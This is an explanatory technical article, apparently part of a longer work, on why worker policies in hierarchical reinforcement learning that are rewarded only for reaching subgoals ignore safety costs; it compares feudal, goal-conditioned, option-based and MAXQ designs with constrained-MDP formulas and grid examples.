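# Why subgoal-trained workers ignore safety costs in hierarchical reinforcement learning

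## Managers, workers and safety costs in hierarchical reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number, called the reward, that measures how well things went, and adjusts its behaviour to increase later rewards. Hierarchical reinforcement learning splits the program into levels. In the common two-level version, a manager picks an intermediate target, called the subgoal, and a worker takes the individual actions meant to reach it. Designers often reward the worker only for reaching the subgoal, which makes it much easier to train. However, this causes trouble when the overall task has a safety requirement, because the worker's reward doesn't include that requirement.

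### The two-level loop

The basic vocabulary comes from ordinary, single-level reinforcement learning, and Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Temporal Structure*, a survey of hierarchical methods, set it out in the standard way. At each time step the environment is in some state. A policy is a rule that turns the state into an action, or into probabilities over actions. The environment then moves to a new state and emits a reward, which is a single number. The return is the sum of all the rewards still to come, with later ones counting for less:

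$$G_t = \sum_{i=t}^{\infty} \gamma^{\,i-t} R_{i+1}$$

Here $R_{i+1}$ is the reward that follows the action at step $i$, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, with $0 \le \gamma < 1$. A value function gives the expected return from a given state under a policy. Learning algorithms estimate these values and shift the policy towards actions that lead to higher ones. So an event that doesn't affect current or future rewards changes neither the values nor the policy.

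A hierarchy runs two such policies at different speeds. Nachum, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, used one to train a simulated four-legged robot that had to push blocks aside or turn them into bridges on its way to a target. Every $k$ steps the manager takes in the current state and outputs a subgoal, which in their system is a desired change in the position of the robot's body and joints. For the next $k$ steps the worker takes in the state together with the subgoal and outputs one action per step. Two kinds of reward arise along the way. The environment emits the task reward, which measures progress on the real task. The hierarchy itself computes an intrinsic reward, which rises as the robot gets closer to the subgoal. When the $k$ steps are over, the manager receives the total task reward for that stretch,

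$$r^h_i = \sum_{t=ki}^{ki+k-1} r(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}),$$

and picks the next subgoal. In this formula $i$ counts the manager's decisions, $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, and $r$ is the task reward.

Nachum and colleagues store experience separately for the two levels. Each worker entry holds the state, the subgoal, the action, the intrinsic reward, and the next state and subgoal. The task rewards go into the manager's entries. An event during those $k$ steps that affects the task reward but not the distance to the subgoal therefore changes the manager's rewards but not the worker's. *S3* (2026), a method for choosing subgoals that the worker can reach reliably, still starts from the same loop.

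The main reason to use two policies is that some goals are very far away. If the environment gives a reward only when the goal is reached, a single-level policy may act at random for a long time without ever receiving one. A worker can start learning sooner because its intrinsic reward varies from the first step, before the task reward carries any useful information. In 2018, Nachum and colleagues tested their hierarchical system on navigation tasks that existing single-level methods could not solve. It learned the tasks from a few million steps of experience, which they equated to a few days of real time. The manager also has to assign credit for success among only a handful of subgoals, rather than hundreds of individual actions.

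The other attraction of hierarchy is reuse. A worker that has learned to open doors can open them in many tasks. Klissarov and colleagues connect this to modularity, because once a worker has mastered a subtask, the rest of the system can draw on the result "without concern for exactly how it was solved". They also acknowledge that a rigid door-opening skill may fail on a door that sticks, and that finding a good hierarchy can take more data than solving the task directly. For safety, the lack of concern for how a subtask was solved matters more than either drawback, because many safety requirements are about how a task is done.

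### Costs and cost limits

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a robot that has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in the way. If the robot earns reward only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over, and it may do so even when going straight through brings only a tiny advantage. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments, adds scratching furniture and bumping into humans as other things the owner would object to. The designer should have specified something closer to Amodei and colleagues' "perform task X subject to common-sense constraints on the environment".

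Such a condition is a side constraint. The robot's task is to get the box across the room, and leaving the vase standing is a condition on how it does so. The distinction seems minor for a single-level robot, which has one policy responsible for both. In a hierarchy, however, the subgoal usually specifies only the task. The robot can reach the subgoal "box at the far wall" with the vase intact or in pieces.

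A designer can account for the vase by subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever it breaks. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give two reasons not to rely on this. First, the designer cannot check in advance which penalty matches the safety requirement. Too small a penalty produces unsafe behaviour, while too severe a one may prevent the robot from learning anything. Second, a fixed penalty does not ensure that the robot meets the requirement during training, even if the finished policy turns out well. They propose using a reward function for the task and separate cost functions for safety.

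The standard framework for this is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. A Markov decision process is the ordinary setting of states, actions and rewards from above. The constrained version adds a cost $c$, a number that the environment emits alongside the reward when something unsafe happens, and a cost limit $d$, the largest total cost allowed over an episode (one complete attempt at the task). The problem is then

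$$\max_{\pi} J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d,$$

where $\pi$ is the policy and

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big], \qquad J_c(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t c(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ means the average over the episodes that the policy produces. For the robot, $c$ might be 1 on every step in which it touches something fragile and 0 otherwise. A person chooses the limit $d$. Once the cost is below $d$, the policy gets no benefit from reducing it further, whereas a penalty would still reward the reduction.

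Because $J_c$ is an average, individual episodes can exceed the limit even when the constraint is met. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) therefore describes the guarantee as only statistical. With $d = 5$, a robot that incurs no cost in 99 episodes and a cost of 500 in the hundredth is within its limit. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, set out stricter versions in which the total cost must stay within the limit in every episode, or the cost must stay below a threshold at every step. When $d$ is small, the average constraint can still limit how often episodes are unsafe. If $c$ counts unsafe steps, the probability that an episode contains any is at most the expected number of them, so a limit of 0.1 keeps that probability at or below 10%.

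The formula for $J_c$ above has no discount factor, but papers differ on whether to include one. *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* (2026) discounts costs but notes that many safe reinforcement learning tasks set the limit on the undiscounted sum over an episode. The limit and the total have to be on the same scale. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a collision at step 500 counts for less than a hundredth of a collision at the start, so a limit meant for the undiscounted sum would allow many late collisions if it were applied to the discounted sum.

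Gorbov, Latyshev and Panov (2026), in *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, formulate the CMDP for two levels, with a manager that maximises task reward and a worker that maximises intrinsic reward. The constraint $J_c(\pi) \le d$ applies to both together, because the total cost depends on which subgoals the manager picks and how the worker pursues them. But the worker's own objective is a sum of intrinsic rewards, so training on it will not enforce the limit unless the designer adds another mechanism. Gorbov and colleagues note that well-known hierarchical methods, including that of Nachum and colleagues, offer no safety guarantee because they either assume that the subgoals themselves are safe or depend on carefully engineered rewards.

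### Three ways for a cost to go missing

Suppose first that the designer of the box-moving robot includes the safety cost in the task reward, as a deduction for a broken vase. The manager picks a subgoal near the far wall, and the worker drives the robot straight at it, breaking the vase on the fourth of ten steps. The deduction lowers the manager's total reward for those ten steps. The worker's intrinsic reward on the fourth step is unaffected, because it depends on the distance to the subgoal, which still shrank. Training can therefore teach the manager that this subgoal turned out badly from this starting point, but it can't teach the worker that the fourth action was the mistake, even though only the worker could have steered around the vase. In the strict form of this design, only the top-level manager receives the environment's reward, a principle that Murphy (2025) calls reward hiding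 in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview. Some other designs do train the lower level on task reward, so a cost included in that reward can affect what the lower level learns.

The designer may instead follow Ray and colleagues' advice and have the environment emit the cost as a separate signal. Engineers can then log it, plot it and compare it with the limit $d$. But if the worker's training objective still contains no cost term, the worker is cost-blind and will break the vase as readily as before. The change can even make the manager worse at avoiding costs, because a deduction in the task reward reaches the manager automatically, while a separate cost signal reaches it only if somebody adds the signal to its objective too. If the signal is in neither objective, neither policy learns from the cost, even if the limit is sensible and every violation is accurately recorded.

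A task can also plainly imply a safety cost that nobody wrote down. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (Tsai, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a household robot that carries a hot drink past a person or a dog. The paper distinguishes the task objective (deliver the drink), the intended safety requirement (do not spill it on a person or animal) and the implemented representation (the rules, costs or constraints the software actually contains). If the implemented rule leaves out the dog, the robot can pass its safety check and still scald the dog.

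Being more careful only partly solves this. Amodei and colleagues point out that a room holds many kinds of "vase", from electrical sockets to walls, and that listing and penalising every disruption may not be feasible. One environment in *AI Safety Gridworlds* reproduces the problem. The program earns reward for reaching a goal tile, but a box blocks the way. The short route pushes the box somewhere it can't be retrieved, while a longer route leaves it movable. The designers prefer the longer route, but the reward doesn't depend on what happens to the box.

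These situations call for different repairs. A cost that is part of the task reward, or has its own signal, is lost when the manager passes a subgoal to the worker, and changing what the worker receives could in principle restore it. If the cost was never written down, the manager lacks it too, so passing every available signal to the worker would not help. Methods that start from the CMDP take $c$ as given, and critics of constrained reinforcement learning object that this merely moves the hard part, since a mistake in the cost function is as dangerous as one in the reward. Ray and colleagues reply that techniques for learning rewards from human data can learn costs as well. They also conjecture that costs transfer between tasks better than rewards do, because a rule against striking a human applies whatever the robot is building. If they are right, costs would be especially useful to give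 to workers, which designers hope to reuse across tasks.

A worker can learn to avoid a hazard that its own reward leaves out, but only if the hazard also affects that reward. If a heavy vase stops the robot, the worker's later intrinsic reward falls, so training pushes the worker away from the vase. A light vase that tips over at a touch has no such effect, even if its owner values it. How often danger and delay coincide depends on the environment, and there is little reason to count on it. Ray and colleagues ran ordinary algorithms with no cost term on their benchmark, Safety Gym, to check whether its tasks were safe by default. They found that good task performance did not automatically bring safe behaviour, though they tested single-level agents trained on the task reward itself.

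## What the worker is rewarded for in feudal, goal-conditioned and option-based designs

Some designs reward the worker only for reaching the subgoal, others train it on the full task reward, and several well-known designs fall in between. If the designer includes a safety cost in the task reward, the worker's reward reflects that cost in some of these designs but not in others. None of their reward formulas has a term for a separate cost signal.

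### Reward hiding and information hiding

In *Feudal Reinforcement Learning* (1993), Dayan and Hinton proposed deliberately withholding the task reward from the lower levels. Their program learns to find a goal in a maze. It divides the maze into quarters, then each quarter into quarters, down to single squares. Each area has a manager, which can order a move north, south, east or west, or a search for the goal inside the area. The manager one level down treats that order as its subgoal and issues more detailed orders, until the lowest level moves the agent by one square.

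Under reward hiding, a manager rewards the level below for carrying out its order, whether or not that serves the larger goal. A sub-manager earns its reward for reaching its subgoal even if the subgoal was a mistake, and earns nothing for missing it even if it happens to achieve what its manager wanted. This lets the lower levels learn to carry out orders early in training, when the upper levels still give poor ones. In a 32-by-32 maze, Dayan and Hinton's feudal program started more slowly than ordinary single-level learning but then improved much faster, and the same pattern appeared after they moved the goal.

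Reward hiding withholds the task's penalties as well as its rewards, so a sub-manager ordered to go east would earn the same reward whether or not it damaged the robot on the way. Managers in this scheme fully control rewards and punishments, so a designer could make them punish damage too, but that would add to the reward-hiding rule.

Information hiding works in both directions. A sub-manager doesn't see the order that its manager got from above. A manager doesn't see the choices that the level below made, and it sees the state only in as much detail as its own orders require. Dayan and Hinton make an exception for whether the level below carried out the order and "some measure of the actual cost" of doing so, which a manager still needs to know. By cost they mean effort, which in the maze is the length of the path. This exception matters for safety because a designer could add damage to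 the same measure, and managers would then learn that some orders have a high cost.

The managers' cost estimates would be imprecise, though. If a trip east costs 10 from one corner of an area and nothing from another, a manager that can't tell the corners apart will learn a cost of about 5 for both, assuming they come up equally often. Dayan and Hinton acknowledge that this coarse view can make a problem insoluble, because what happens next depends on details that the manager's state leaves out. Their program updates a manager's estimates only when the levels below did what it ordered. If the robot damaged itself and ended up in the wrong area, the manager would learn nothing from the accident.

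Hiding the reward from the worker was already optional in the early 1990s. Dayan and Hinton describe a 1992 system by Jameson that gave both levels the same reinforcement from the environment and learned to balance a pole for long periods.

### The mixed reward in FeUdal Networks

Vezhnevets, Osindero and colleagues (2017), in *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, revived the feudal idea with neural networks and tested it on Atari games and in a 3D environment. Their manager converts what is on the screen into a list of numbers, the latent state, and learns for itself what those numbers should represent. The subgoal $g_t$ is a direction in which the latent state should change. The worker's intrinsic reward measures how well recent changes match the recent subgoals:

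$$r^I_t = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} d_{\cos}(s_t - s_{t-i},\, g_{t-i}), \qquad d_{\cos}(u,v) = \frac{u^\top v}{|u||v|}$$

Here $s_t$ is the latent state, $k$ is the number of steps over which the manager plans, and $d_{\cos}$ is the cosine of the angle between two directions. The cosine equals 1 when the latent state has moved in the direction set by the manager, 0 when it has moved at right angles to that direction, and −1 when it has moved the opposite way.

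Vezhnevets and colleagues describe their approach as softer than the complete concealment of 1993, because they keep the task reward in the worker's objective. The worker maximises

$$G_t + \alpha\, G^I_t,$$

where $G_t$ is the return from task rewards, $G^I_t$ is the corresponding return from intrinsic rewards, and $\alpha$ is a weight that the designer sets. The manager learns from the task reward alone.

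A safety cost can therefore affect this worker if the task reward includes it, and the size of the effect depends on $\alpha$. Suppose that breaking a vase lowers the task reward by 1, and that steering around it lowers the intrinsic return by 3 because the robot has to leave the requested direction. If nothing else differs, the worker does better by steering around the vase only when $3\alpha < 1$, or $\alpha < 1/3$. Designers choose $\alpha$ to make the worker follow subgoals, and a value that works well for that may be far too high for the worker to avoid the vase.

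Delay can weaken the cost further. Vezhnevets and colleagues note that the two levels can use different discount factors, so that the worker focuses on immediate rewards and the manager on longer-term ones. A penalty that arrives 50 steps after the action that caused it keeps about 61% of its weight with a discount factor of 0.99, but only about 8% with 0.95. A worker with the lower discount factor would still learn to avoid an immediate collision, but would barely learn to avoid damage that appears much later.

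In this design, safety can also influence the worker through its subgoals. A direction in a learned space can represent more than physical movement, and Vezhnevets and colleagues give evading an enemy and swimming up for air as examples of behaviour a subgoal might produce. If avoiding a hazard raises the task reward, the manager could learn to set subgoals that lead the worker to avoid it.

Later designs mostly dropped the mixed reward. When Nachum and colleagues compared their system with FeUdal Networks, they re-created its directional reward, its learned subgoal space and its way of training the manager. They didn't list the mixed reward among the components, so the re-creation's poor scores are little evidence of whether mixing was a good idea.

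### Rewards that depend only on the subgoal

Nachum and colleagues call their system HIRO. Its worker earns

$$r_t = -\lVert s_t + g_t - s_{t+1} \rVert_2.$$

The subgoal $g_t$ is a desired change in state, so $s_t + g_t$ is the manager's target state. The next state is $s_{t+1}$, and the double bars mean straight-line distance. After each step, the system recomputes the subgoal as $g_{t+1} = s_t + g_t - s_{t+1}$, which keeps the target state fixed while the robot moves.

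The worker's reward depends only on the quantities inside the bars. In principle, a subgoal could cover everything the robot observes, including whether a vase is upright. Breaking the vase would then move the state away from the subgoal and lower the reward on every later step. In the experiments, however, subgoals covered only the robot's body and joints. Even if a subgoal covered the whole state, the reward would not reflect harm that the state does not record.

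In Ant Gather, one of their test tasks, a four-legged robot called the ant collects apples, which add 1 point each, and should avoid bombs, which subtract 1 point each. Apples and bombs appear in random places at the start of each episode. The worker's input includes depth readings of the ant's surroundings in all directions. But a step that takes the ant from 5 units away from its subgoal to 4 units away gives the worker a reward of −4 whether the ant lands on bare floor or on a bomb, because the bomb lowers only the manager's total.

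HIRO averaged about 3 points on Ant Gather. The score is the number of apples minus the number of bombs, so it doesn't show how well the ant avoided bombs. Three apples and no bombs would score the same as eight apples and five bombs. Nachum and colleagues also tried a variant in which they trained the worker on random subgoals for 2 million steps, froze it, and then trained the manager alone, and this variant scored higher than the full system. Evidently the worker doesn't need to learn anything about bombs to get a good score, at least in a simple arena where the manager can steer the ant by choosing subgoals.

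Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Adjacency-Constrained Subgoals in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, developed HRAC, which restricts the manager to subgoals that the worker can reach within $k$ steps. They state outright that the worker has "no direct access to this external reward". It earns

$$r^l_t = -D(g_t, \varphi(s_{t+1})),$$

where $D$ is a distance and $\varphi$ picks out the part of the state that subgoals refer to. In all of their tasks that part is the robot's location on the floor, two numbers in total, which is even less than in HIRO. The tasks with simulated robots use straight-line distance for $D$. In the grid mazes the worker instead earns 1 when it is within half a square of the subgoal in both directions.

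Zhang and colleagues prove that their restriction on subgoals doesn't make the best achievable hierarchy worse in deterministic environments where every state can be reached from every other. The proof assumes an optimal worker, defined as one that reaches each subgoal in the fewest expected steps, so even the ideal worker ignores safety costs. They compare restricted and unrestricted managers that use this same worker, so the proof doesn't establish whether a more careful worker would earn more task reward.

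In Hierarchical Actor-Critic (HAC), the manager also receives no signal about safety costs the worker incurs on the way to a subgoal. Levy, Platt and colleagues designed HAC in *Learning Multi-Level Hierarchies with Hindsight* (2017) so that two or more levels could learn at the same time. Each level earns −1 for every action until it reaches its goal, however close it is, and 0 when it does. *Inter-Level Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out that these all-or-nothing rewards give the worker much sparser feedback, and uses distance-based rewards in its version of HAC.

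The manager misses the cost because of how HAC handles failure. Suppose the manager asks for state A, and the worker uses up its five steps and ends in state B. HAC then records the attempt as if the manager had asked for B and an ideal worker had gone there. The ideal worker's path is unknown, so Levy and colleagues require that the manager's reward depend only on the state the robot reached and the goal, not on the path taken. If the robot hit something on the way to B, the manager's record still shows that it chose B, reached B and received a reward of −1. Under this requirement, a designer could add a cost for ending up in a dangerous state, but not for passing through one.

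HAC similarly rewrites the worker's records, replacing the original goal with a state that the robot actually reached. The revised record shows a successful route to that state, even if the route included a collision. HAC sometimes penalises the manager for a subgoal that the worker fails to reach, but this penalty concerns feasibility, not safety.

Distance-only rewards are still in use. In *S3*, from July 2026, the worker's reward is the negative distance to the requested state, the same reward HIRO used in 2018. *S3* describes closeness to the subgoal as the usual training signal for workers in state-of-the-art methods. *S3* adds a new intrinsic reward for predictable subgoals, but only the manager receives it.

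### Options trained on the task or on a subgoal

An option is a reusable sub-policy with a rule for where it may start and when it ends. The definition leaves open what the option trains on. Sutton, Machado and colleagues (2022), in *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a general formula that makes the alternatives easy to compare. An option tries to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j=1}^{K} \gamma^{\,j-1} u(S_j) + \gamma^{K-1} z(S_K)\Big],$$

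where $u(S_j)$ is what it earns at step $j$, $K$ is the step at which it stops, and $z(S_K)$ is what it earns for stopping where it does. A cost that arises along the way can only enter through $u$.

In a shortest-path option, the per-step reward $u$ is −1, the stopping value $z$ is 0 at the subgoal, and the option can't stop anywhere else. This is close to HAC's reward and ignores costs in the same way. Sutton and colleagues report that subtasks in most earlier work ignore the task reward. They propose "reward-respecting" options, in which $u$ is the task reward and $z$ is the estimated value of the final state plus a bonus for reaching the subgoal.

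One example compares a shortest-path option with a reward-respecting option in a grid of two rooms joined by a hallway. The agent starts in one room and earns 1 point for reaching a goal in the other. Between the start and the hallway is a field where the agent loses 1 point with every step. The shortest-path option for reaching the hallway crosses the field, while the reward-respecting option goes around it.

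Putting the penalty into the option's reward isn't always enough. Sutton and colleagues varied the bonus for reaching the hallway. With a bonus weight of 1 the option avoided the field, with 10 its behaviour was intermediate, and with 100 it took the shortest path again. This happens because the discount factor is 0.99, so each step of delay reduces the value of the bonus by about 1%. With a bonus of 1, that loss is 0.01, far less than the penalty for a step in the field. With a bonus of 100, the loss is about 1, roughly equal to the penalty. The same trade-off arises in FeUdal Networks, where $\alpha$ corresponds to the bonus.

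Sutton and colleagues were studying how fast a program can plan, and the field stands for any negative reward, dangerous or not. Planning was much faster with the reward-respecting option, but planning with the shortest-path option also found the best route eventually, because the planner could choose single steps instead of the option and walk around the field. HIRO's manager can't bypass its worker in this way, since only the worker can move the robot.

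Option-critic, which Bacon, Harb and Precup published in 2017, trains its options on the task reward without any subgoals. As Sutton and colleagues describe it, the options start out random and then improve together on a single overall objective. Any penalty in the task reward therefore counts for the option that incurs it. (Safe Option-Critic, a variant covered later among the methods that penalise the worker, builds on this design.)

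Training options on the task reward has drawbacks. Nachum and colleagues could not get option-critic to perform reasonably on their robot tasks, probably because it is hard to learn to walk from the task reward alone. Vezhnevets and colleagues report that options trained this way tend to degenerate, so that either one option solves the whole task or the upper level switches options at every step. In both cases the hierarchy more or less disappears, along with its advantages. According to Sutton and colleagues, option-critic also learns poorly about places it seldom visits. An option that avoids a hazard on its usual route may not avoid it after starting somewhere unfamiliar.

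### Real rewards and pseudo-rewards in MAXQ

MAXQ lets a worker have both a subgoal and the task reward. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* (2000), Dietterich asks the programmer to divide the task into subtasks, each with a condition for when it ends. In his main example, a taxi in a small grid picks up a passenger and drives them to a destination. The task consists of "get" and "put", which both call a third subtask, "navigate". The taxi loses 1 point for every action and another 10 for an illegal attempt to pick up or put down the passenger, and it earns 20 for a successful delivery.

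The value of subtask $i$ under a policy $\pi$ is the expected sum of the ordinary task rewards while it runs:

$$V^{\pi}(i,s) = \mathbb{E}\{r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots \mid s_t = s, \pi\},$$

where the sum stops when the subtask ends. If the grid contained a pothole that cost 10 points, that deduction would appear in the value of "navigate" at the moment the taxi hit it. The subtask also receives a pseudo-reward on ending, which rates the final state. Typically it is 0 for reaching the subgoal and negative for ending anywhere else. A large enough pseudo-reward could outweigh the pothole, much as the bonus of 100 outweighed the field.

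The manager receives the cost as well. Dietterich proves that when a subtask calls another one, the reward it gets for that call is the value of the subtask it called:

$$V^{\pi}(i,s) = V^{\pi}(\pi_i(s),s) + \sum_{s',N} P^{\pi}_i(s',N \mid s,\pi_i(s))\,\gamma^N V^{\pi}(i,s').$$

Here $\pi_i(s)$ is the subtask that $i$ calls in state $s$, and $P^{\pi}_i$ is the probability that it ends in state $s'$ after $N$ steps. The first term includes the pothole, so "get" and "put" can take it into account when they choose where to send the taxi. This calculation excludes the pseudo-reward. As *Hierarchical Linearly-Solvable Markov Decision Problems* (2016) explains, MAXQ's learning algorithm keeps two value estimates for each subtask. One includes the pseudo-reward and shapes the subtask's own policy, and the other leaves it out.

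Each subtask's reward sum covers only what happens before the subtask ends, and Dietterich guarantees only recursive optimality, meaning each subtask is optimal given the subtasks below it. MAXQ also encourages designers to leave variables out of a subtask's state, which greatly speeds up learning. The "Navigate" subtask, for example, ignores whether the taxi is carrying a passenger. If potholes reduced the reward only when a passenger was on board, Navigate would receive the deductions without the information needed to predict them. Dietterich gives five conditions for leaving out variables safely, and a designer who adds a safety cost would have to check them again.

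### Why observing a hazard is not enough

Leaving out a variable creates the opposite problem to the one in Ant Gather. There, the worker observes the bombs, but its reward doesn't depend on them, so training gives it no incentive to avoid them.

To see this, split the state into the robot's position $x$ and the hazard readings $b$. Suppose that hazards don't affect how the robot moves and that the intrinsic reward depends only on position. Let $Q^*(x,b,g,a)$ be the highest return that the worker can expect after taking action $a$ with subgoal $g$. Then for any two sets of readings $b$ and $b'$,

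$$Q^*(x,b,g,a) = Q^*(x,b',g,a),$$

because the same actions lead to the same positions and the same rewards. The best action with a bomb straight ahead is also the best action with the bomb removed. A larger network or more training would only bring the worker closer to ignoring the readings altogether.

Observation still matters for repairing the design, because a worker that observes hazards can learn to avoid them once a designer adds cost to its reward. A worker that doesn't observe them can at best become more cautious everywhere. The table below therefore lists reward and observation separately. Its second column assumes that the task reward includes the cost.

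| Design | Does the worker's reward contain the cost? | Does the worker observe hazards? | What the manager sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feudal reinforcement learning (1993) | No | Only as locations in a fixed maze | A coarse state, whether the level below carried out the order, and the path length |
| FeUdal Networks | Yes, with less influence as α grows | Yes, if they appear on the screen | The screen and the task reward |
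| HIRO and HRAC | No | Yes, if the state includes them, as in Ant Gather | The state when it sets a subgoal, and the total task reward until the next one |
| S3 | No | Yes, if the state includes them | The same as in HIRO, plus an intrinsic reward for predictable subgoals |
| Hierarchical Actor-Critic | No | Yes, if the state includes them | The state reached, and −1 or 0 depending on whether it is the goal |
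| Shortest-path options | No | Yes, if the state includes them | Where the option ends and the task reward earned on the way |
| Reward-respecting options | Yes, but a large subgoal bonus can outweigh it | Yes, if the state includes them | Where the option ends and the task reward earned on the way |
| Option-critic | Yes | Yes, if the state includes them | Where the option ends and the task reward earned on the way |
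| MAXQ | Yes, while the subtask runs | Yes, unless the designer left them out of the subtask's state | The task reward expected from the subtask, without the pseudo-reward |

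## How training on subgoal reaching selects unsafe routes

A worker whose reward includes no penalty for hazards may still happen to avoid them, depending on which routes earn the most intrinsic reward. These are usually the short ones. When a hazard lies on the shortest route, further training makes the worker cross it more reliably.

### Why the cost drops out of the gradient

Suppose a worker can reach its subgoal by route A, which crosses a hazard, or by route B, which does not. Let $p$ be the probability that its current policy takes A, and let $R_A$ and $R_B$ be the intrinsic returns of the two routes. The worker's expected intrinsic return, and the rate at which it changes with $p$, are

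$$\eta_w = p\,R_A + (1-p)\,R_B, \qquad \frac{d\eta_w}{dp} = R_A - R_B.$$

Training follows this gradient, so it raises $p$ if A earns more and lowers it if B does. The safety cost of crossing the hazard appears in neither formula. If the routes earn the same, the gradient is zero and $p$ depends only on the initial settings and random noise. Training then gives a worker that starts out taking A on half its trips no incentive to take it less often, whether the crossing scratches a table leg or injures someone.

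A neural network has many parameters instead of a single $p$, but the argument carries over. A common way to train such a worker uses the gradient

$$\nabla_\theta\, \eta_w = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \pi_w(s,g)\; \nabla_a Q_w(s,g,a)\big|_{a=\pi_w(s,g)}\big].$$

Here $\theta$ is the network's parameters, $\pi_w(s,g)$ is the action it outputs in state $s$ with subgoal $g$, and $Q_w$ is a learned estimate of the intrinsic return after action $a$. The second factor gives the change in action that would raise the intrinsic return, and the first gives the change in parameters that would produce that change in action. In HRAC, as Gorbov and colleagues write it, the worker's loss consists only of $-Q_w$.

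A manager that learns from the safety cost can affect the worker indirectly by setting different subgoals. This changes the situations in which the worker trains, but not which route earns the most reward in any given situation.

Connecting the two levels more closely doesn't necessarily make the worker safer. *Inter-Level Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* notes that the manager and worker share no gradients in the standard setup. Its method adds a weighted copy of the worker's intrinsic return to the manager's objective, so the manager learns to set subgoals the worker can reach. The best score on Ant Gather rose from about 3.0 to 4.1. But the new gradient runs from the worker's reward to the manager, so the worker's own reward still includes no penalty for stepping on a bomb.

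### A six-step route and a ten-step route

In a grid example, the worker's subgoal is six cells straight ahead. A hazardous patch covers three of the cells in between, each with a safety cost of 1, and is wide enough that going around it takes ten steps. The worker receives a reward of −1 per step until it reaches the subgoal.

The direct route earns −6 and the detour earns −10, so the gradient $R_A - R_B$ is 4 and training pushes $p$ towards 1. The direct route's safety cost of 3 does not affect the gradient, and a larger cost would not either.

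Now subtract a penalty of $\lambda$ per unit of cost from the worker's reward. The direct route earns $-(6+3\lambda)$, and the detour still earns −10. The worker switches only when $6 + 3\lambda > 10$, that is, when $\lambda > 4/3$. In general, $\lambda$ has to exceed the number of extra steps divided by the cost they avoid. A penalty of 2 would be enough here, but not if the detour took 16 steps. (How to choose such penalties comes up later, along with the methods that use them.)

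Discounting favors the faster route even without a penalty for each step. With a discount factor of 0.95, a worker that receives a reward of 1 on arrival and nothing before it values the direct route at 0.77 and the detour at 0.63. A deadline adds to the pressure for speed. If the manager replaces the subgoal every eight steps, a worker on the detour never reaches the subgoal before it changes.

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Hard Exploration Problems* (Pankayaraj and Varakantham, 2023) tests a similar choice in a grid of four rooms. The short path to the goal runs through pits that each incur a cost of 10, and a longer path avoids most of them. An ordinary hierarchy with no cost term exceeded the cost limit of 30, which allows three pits. The paper's own method, which penalises the worker for cost, stayed within the limit and earned the same task reward, so the ordinary hierarchy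 could have gained only a shorter trip by crossing the pits.

### Detours under a distance reward

Many workers earn the negative distance to the subgoal at each step, as in HIRO. This makes detours look much worse. On the direct route, the distances after each step are 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, for a return of −15. The best detour goes one step forward, two sideways, four forward, two back into line and one forward. Its straight-line distances are roughly

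$$5,\; 5.10,\; 5.39,\; 4.47,\; 3.61,\; 2.83,\; 2.24,\; 1.41,\; 1,\; 0,$$

which gives a return of about −31. The gap between the routes has grown from 4 to 16, so the penalty needed to close it is now about 5.35 per unit of cost, four times as high as before.

Part of the gap arises because a worker on the detour spends longer far from the subgoal. The two sideways steps widen the gap because they take the worker further away and earn less reward than standing still. Around a long wall, a worker may have to take many such steps before it starts getting closer to the subgoal.

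Gorbov and colleagues ran into this problem with single-level agents in a C-shaped maze, where the reward was also based on straight-line distance. Three methods designed to respect a cost limit never reached the goal, and their agents met the limit mainly by staying put. Gorbov and colleagues blame the reward, because an agent has to accept lower rewards for a while to get around the obstacle. Pankayaraj and Varakantham similarly warn that combining a distance reward with a cost limit can make it worthwhile for the worker to give up on the subgoal, and they reward their worker only when it arrives.

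Rewarding progress, meaning the reduction in distance at each step, penalizes detours less. Both routes in the example start 6 units from the subgoal and reach it, so without discounting both earn a total of 6. Any positive safety penalty on the direct route then favours the detour. With discounting, the direct route again scores slightly higher because it earns its reward sooner.

Training can select a very damaging route even when its advantage is slight. *HASARD* (Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy, 2025), a safety benchmark built on the video game Doom, includes a task in which agents must get to the bottom of a cave. They earn reward for each unit of depth, and damage from falls counts as cost. These agents aren't hierarchical, but their reward has the same form as that of a worker with the subgoal "bottom of the cave". PPO, a standard algorithm, was trained without the cost and learned to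 leap straight down, earning a reward of 243 and incurring a cost of 476. One unbroken fall of that depth would incur a cost of 477 under the game's damage formula.

When Tomilin and colleagues subtracted the cost from the reward, the same algorithm earned 238 and incurred a cost of less than 1. The safe way down therefore earned only about 2% less reward, and the cost-blind agent took nearly the maximum damage while gaining that 2%. They also varied the weight on cost. The cost stayed at around 400 with weights of 0.1 and 0.5, but dropped to about 2 with a weight of 1. The grid example has the same kind of abrupt switch at $\lambda = 4/3$.

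### Indifference to cost and preference for it

A worker that reliably walks through hazards may be indifferent to them, even though it can look as if it is seeking them out. The two cases differ in the weight $w$ in the objective $R + wC$, where $R$ is the intrinsic return and $C$ is the total cost. The weight is zero for an indifferent, or cost-blind, worker, positive for one that prefers to cause harm, and negative for a careful one.

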